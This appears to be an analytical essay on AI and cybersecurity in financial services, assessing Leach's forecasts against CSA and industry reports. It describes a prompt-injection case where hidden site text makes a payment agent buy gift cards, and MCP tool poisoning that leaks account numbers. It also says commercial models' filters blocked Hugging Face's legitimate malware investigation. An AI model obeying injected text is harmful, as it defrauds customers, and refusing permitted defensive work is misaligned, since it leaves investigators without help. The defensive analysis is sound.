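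AI agents complicate card payments, which today depend on evidence that the cardholder approved them, such as a tap or a code. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Is Financial Services Ready for Agentic Payments?* (2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to book the cheapest refundable flight under $600. The customer has approved a goal, but the agent chooses the airline, the fare and when to pay.

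Suppose the agent visits a travel site where a criminal has hidden instructions for AI agents to buy $500 of gift cards. If the bank checks only that the agent belongs to a real customer, it will approve the purchase. A better system would let the customer limit the agent's payment permission to one purchase from an airline, for less than $600, before midnight. The bank would then refuse the gift cards, even though the agent had followed the hidden instructions.

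The permission would not stop every mistake. If the agent bought a nonrefundable $580 ticket, the bank would see an airline and an acceptable price. It could catch the error only if the airline sent the fare conditions with the payment, which would require merchants, card networks and banks to agree on a format. Otherwise the customer would have to dispute the charge, and the log would need to show the original request and what the agent saw on the page. The customer also needs a way to cancel the permission, and the cancellation has to take effect at once, even if the agent is partway through a purchase.

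This case partly challenges Leach's general view that organizations can handle AI by extending existing standards. Least privilege and logging carry over from PCI DSS with little change, but proof of consent does not, because the old proof depended on a person being there. Still, "entirely new" may also be too strong, since the established card networks are at least trying to adapt what they have. According to the survey report, Visa and Mastercard had both launched services for agent payments by the end of 2025, and Visa had completed hundreds of transactions with its partners.

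### The Model Context Protocol

An agent needs a connection to other software to book a flight or open a loan file. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for these connections. Without a standard, a company with five models and 20 tools might need 100 separate connectors, one for each pair. With MCP, it would need 25, one for each model and one for each tool.

In the 2025 interview, Leach was enthusiastic about MCP and a similar standard for communication between agents, expecting them to make companies less dependent on one vendor, give them "a clearer governance model", and reduce risk across the whole system. Vendor dependence is a real complaint, since 20 percent of survey respondents named dependence on a single cloud provider or limited portability as a barrier to better cloud security.

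The 2026 report, to which Leach contributed, is more cautious and lists four dangers of MCP and similar designs: tool poisoning, connectors with too much access, unsafe tool descriptions, and weak limits on who may do what. This warning comes from the closing analysis by the CSA's AI agent and human reviewers, so it is not evidence that Leach changed his mind. Respondents seemed less worried, as only 9 percent chose the option covering MCP-related threats and tampering with tools.

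The dangers come from the written tool descriptions that make MCP convenient. The model reads each description to learn what the tool does and when to use it. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in that text. For example, an attacker might add an instruction to a currency converter's description so that the model includes the customer's account number with every request, while the employee who asked for the conversion sees only the correct exchange rate.

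Leach's hopes and the report's warnings are compatible. A common standard makes a bank's connections easier to inspect and log, because there is one kind instead of 100 different connectors. But a single flaw in the standard can affect everyone who uses it, so the claim that MCP reduces risk across the system is the weakest part of Leach's case for it. The risk also depends heavily on who can add a tool. Leach advises treating any AI system like a new supplier, with a review and a small trial, but an employee may be able to connect an agent to a stranger's tool in a few minutes. To ensure the review happens, a bank has to block unapproved connections until someone has read the tool's description and decided what the tool may access.

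## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

In a guest article written after the 2025 RSA Conference, a large annual gathering of the security industry, Leach was not hopeful, "at least not yet", that AI would help defenders more than criminals, although Leach had kept hearing at the conference that most security professionals expected it to. Leach's reason was that attackers could adopt AI faster. People with bad intentions and no technical skill could already get chatbots that help with attacks, while companies that bought AI security tools would need a long period of learning and retraining before they used them well.

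Evidence from 2026 more strongly supports the worry that AI speeds up attacks than the worry that it lets amateurs launch them. Attackers are exploiting software flaws faster, and Google says one group has automated a whole attack. It is much less clear that many unskilled people have begun launching attacks.

### The threats on the 2023 slides

The Cloud Security Alliance slides from Leach's 2023 keynote warn of "Vishing attacks and deep fake bio attacks". Vishing is phishing by voice, such as a caller posing as the IT help desk to get an employee's password. Deep fake bio attacks use faked biometrics, such as an imitation of a customer's face or voice. The slides also forecast an "expanded number of malicious actors" and list polymorphic code, WormGPT and FraudGPT among the threats already in use.

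Polymorphic code is malware that changes its form with each copy. A basic virus scanner looks for a known sequence of bytes, so reordering the instructions can hide a program that still steals the same files. Criminals did this long before LLMs existed, but a model could make the changes more varied. Scanners that monitor what a program does have a better chance of catching it, because copying 4,000 customer files looks much the same even when the code is different.

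Evidence of AI in working malware is growing but still mixed. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* describes autonomous malware that uses Google's Gemini model, which is a weakness because Google can close the account. But PromptLock, which security companies spent weeks discussing as the first AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a university research project. No criminal had ever used it, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026).

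WormGPT and FraudGPT are chatbots for criminals that don't refuse requests the way ordinary chatbots do. By 2025 Leach was naming GhostGPT and WolfGPT instead. The supply of uncensored models matters more than the brands, and criminal groups are beginning to benefit from it, according to Cisco Talos' *Spy vs spy*. If a criminal runs such a model on a private machine, no supplier can see the requests or block them.

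### How a fake voice or face passes a check

A bank that identifies callers by voice first records the customer and converts the recording into numbers that describe the voice. On the next call, software converts the caller's speech in the same way and accepts the caller if the two sets of numbers are close enough. Voice-cloning software learns from a recording of the customer and generates new speech with the same vocal features. Because the bank's software checks only those features, it accepts a good clone.

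Face checks work in a similar way. Some also ask the person to blink or turn their head, but a live face swap copies the criminal's own movements. The criminal may be able to send the altered video to the bank's app in place of the camera's picture.

People check a caller's identity by eye and ear. The Cloud Security Alliance survey report cites a case at the engineering firm Arup, made public in February 2024, in which a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior executives. The criminals did not need to break into the payment system, because the worker already had access to it. SiliconANGLE's *Security practices must evolve to battle growing deepfake sophistication* (2025) explains that an LLM can make such a call more convincing by writing what the executive would plausibly say.

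The checks that still work against deepfakes don't depend on how someone looks or sounds. If the Arup worker had hung up and called the executive's number in the company directory, the real executive would have answered. A second approver could also have stopped the payment, but only by confirming it separately rather than joining the same call.

A hardware security key protects logins by using a stored secret to sign a fresh challenge from the bank's website, which a criminal can't do with a cloned face. A fingerprint that unlocks a key inside the customer's phone is also fairly safe, because the criminal would need the phone. Codes sent by text message are weaker, since a caller can persuade the victim to read one aloud. A hardware key doesn't protect the account if the help desk will register a new one for anyone who sounds convincing.

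In the PCI Security Standards Council interview, Leach says AI can sometimes detect faked biometrics, but that it is "unrealistic to assume that defensive AI will always stay ahead". The claim is modest, since a single failure would disprove "always", and it concerns authentication rather than the whole contest between attackers and defenders. Still, a bank shouldn't let a large payment depend on a detector alone, because criminals who can get hold of the detector can keep adjusting a fake until it passes.

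Voice phishing accounted for 23 percent of cloud-related security incidents in Google's M-Trends 2026 report. This supports Leach's warning about voice phishing, but the figure doesn't separate calls that used cloned voices from calls that used real ones.

### Why few respondents named these threats

In the 2026 survey, 16 percent of respondents put AI-amplified social engineering, including deepfakes, among their top three AI risks, and 12 percent named automated or AI-driven attacks that evade traditional detection.

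A threat can be serious even if few people rank it among their top concerns. In the survey report, only 9 percent of respondents put ransomware among their top three cloud risks, but the report also cites a finding that ransomware had hit 65 percent of financial services IT professionals in 2024. People may leave a threat off a short list because they are used to it or think they have it under control.

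The survey's wording also matters, because it asked about risks "when using AI", and criminals can use a deepfake call to rob a company that uses no AI. A respondent could be very worried about such calls and still choose three other answers. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, asked security professionals a different question, and 87 percent said they were seeing more AI-driven threats, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *87% of Security Professionals See More AI Threats*. Both surveys record impressions, and a person fooled by a cloned voice may never find out that it was cloned.

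### What defenders gain

Among organizations that use AI agents, 47 percent apply them to security and IT operations, or about 29 percent of all respondents. In his 2023 slides, Leach forecast that people who hunt for intruders would "correlate data much faster". Suppose an employee's account logs in from a new country, starts forwarding email to an outside address and downloads thousands of customer files. Three separate systems may record these events, and each event could be harmless on its own. An AI tool can put them on one timeline in seconds and suggest a stolen password as the cause. By 2025, Leach described this kind of alert analysis as already in use, with AI as an "always-on analyst" alongside staff.

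The slides also mention AI-powered fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash, because a crash may reveal a flaw that an attacker could use. An LLM can read the code and write inputs that reach rarely tested parts. Automated patching then tries a fix on a test machine, installs it on a few computers, and installs it on the rest if nothing breaks. Leach expects AI to keep better inventories of the components inside software, though he calls the existing standard "a low bar". With a good inventory, a bank can quickly find every program that contains a newly discovered flaw.

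One of Leach's suggestions for more routine work is security training tailored to each department, so that payroll clerks practice on a fake request to change someone's bank details. Leach cites an EY finding that 94 percent of employees trained within the last year felt security had become a personal goal. That measures attitudes, and a better test would be whether the clerks call back to confirm the request before changing the details.

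The other suggestion is to use AI to check compliance continuously. If a developer connects a marketing tool to a payment database, AI could flag the company's diagram of its card data as out of date the same day. An annual assessment might not catch the change for months.

### What Valid-AI-ted can establish

The CSA has taken its own step toward automated compliance with Valid-AI-ted, a tool that checks STAR Registry questionnaires. An LLM grades each of a cloud provider's answers against the CSA's guidance (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). The provider receives the scores privately and earns a public badge if it passes. In *Valid-AI-ted*, CSA chief executive Jim Reavis (2025) promises feedback in minutes instead of weeks. The registry held more than 4,000 assessments at the time.

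Such a review can show that the answers are complete and clear and that the controls they describe match the guidance, but not that the controls exist. If a provider writes that it closes departing employees' accounts within 24 hours, the tool should score that answer well. To find out whether it is true, someone has to list the employees who left last month and look up when their accounts were closed.

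CSA members can resubmit as often as they like, and other providers up to ten times. Honest providers can use the feedback to fix weak controls, but it also lets careless ones reword their submissions without fixing the controls.

The launch announcement claimed more than the method can support, presenting the tool as assurance that the provider had "achieved a robust security baseline". A November release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) about the version for AI services was more careful, and tied the badge to benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". The CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* states that this route involves no third-party audit, which begins at Level 2. Reavis hopes the tool will eventually draw on audit logs and live configuration data, which would come much closer to testing the controls themselves.

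### The 2023 forecasts in 2026

Leach's slides presented the automated search for software flaws as a benefit to defenders, but criminals now use AI for similar work. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no fix yet. This one bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers, and the criminals planned to use it against many victims at once.

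Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented the attack. AI had helped the criminals build the exploit, but it had not made them competent to use it. Their errors probably got in the way too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), and the flaw now has a patch.

The forecast that automated patching would "only increase in significance" has held up well. AFCEA, an association for military and security technology professionals, reports that attackers using AI now exploit zero-day flaws in days or weeks, which used to take months. If attackers turn published fixes into exploits at a similar pace, monthly patching becomes dangerous. Suppose suppliers release fixes at random times and a company installs them every 30 days. The company would install every fix in time if attackers needed two months to build an exploit, but if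 they needed five days, it would install five out of six fixes too late, leaving those flaws open to attack for 12.5 days on average.

The CSAI Foundation, which Leach now heads, promotes a fall 2026 paper that calls patching in scheduled batches "increasingly insufficient". Companies may be slow to act on this, since only 15 percent of survey respondents listed managing workload vulnerabilities as a priority for the next year.

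The balance could shift toward defenders over time. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, which is compatible with Leach's "not yet". A developer who fixes a flaw before releasing a program prevents every attacker from exploiting it. But companies still run a lot of old software, and AFCEA quotes the security executive Alex Stamos as saying that the industry may have to rebuild much of its basic infrastructure.

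The forecast of more attackers is harder to judge. In September 2026, Google warned that AI was giving attackers with few resources the reach of a nation-state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the growing use of AI agents in attacks and attributed the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that their system, exploit_agent, gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. Defenders who watch their logs therefore have a chance to detect such attacks.

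MalwareTech argues that most attackers have not adopted generative AI, and that the rare AI attack makes headlines while ordinary phishing doesn't. Google and MalwareTech could both be right, since Google is describing the most advanced attackers and MalwareTech the typical ones. Google also sells security services, so it stands to gain from alarm about attacks. To confirm Leach's forecast, researchers would have to count the attackers who could not have carried out their attacks without AI, which is difficult because a criminal's skill before using AI is hard to observe.

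Leach's forecast about training has held up worst. On a 2023 slide, Leach predicted that prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests to an AI model, would be "mandatory training" for analysts who monitor security alerts. In the 2025 interview, Leach said that within a year the models were asking clarifying questions themselves, and that results improved dramatically without skill at prompting. This undercuts the forecast, though Leach did not mention it. Analysts still need to recognize a wrong answer, which takes knowledge of security more than skill with prompts.

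### How much to leave to the machine

The first risk Leach names in the interview is relying on AI decisions without human oversight. Kevin Mandia, a veteran security executive, takes nearly the opposite view of cyber defense. "You can't have a human in the loop," he told the Wall Street Journal, because the response would be too slow. According to Google Cloud, the median time between a successful break-in and the handover of access to another attacker fell from eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds, which is barely enough time for an analyst to read the alert.

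Seampoint's *Speed Is a Trap*, which quotes Mandia, objects that an AI defender is always guessing from patterns and that even 99 percent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. If a bank's systems record a million events a day and ten of them belong to attacks, a detector that is right 99 percent of the time will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless events. Locking an account after every alert would lock out about 1,000 legitimate users for each attacker.

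A bank can get some of the speed of AI and limit the damage by letting it act alone only when the action is easy to undo. For example, the AI might suspend a login for ten minutes when several warning signs appear together, but a person would have to approve wiping a server or stopping payments. Leach's warning applies most strongly to actions that are hard to undo, though he does not make this distinction in the interview.

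Defenders can also face restrictions that criminals avoid. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated an attack, the first commercial models it tried blocked the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting malicious code from the attacker who wrote it. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, according to SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed*. Leach worries about this kind of unreadiness, which a security team can avoid by testing its chosen model on real malware before an attack.
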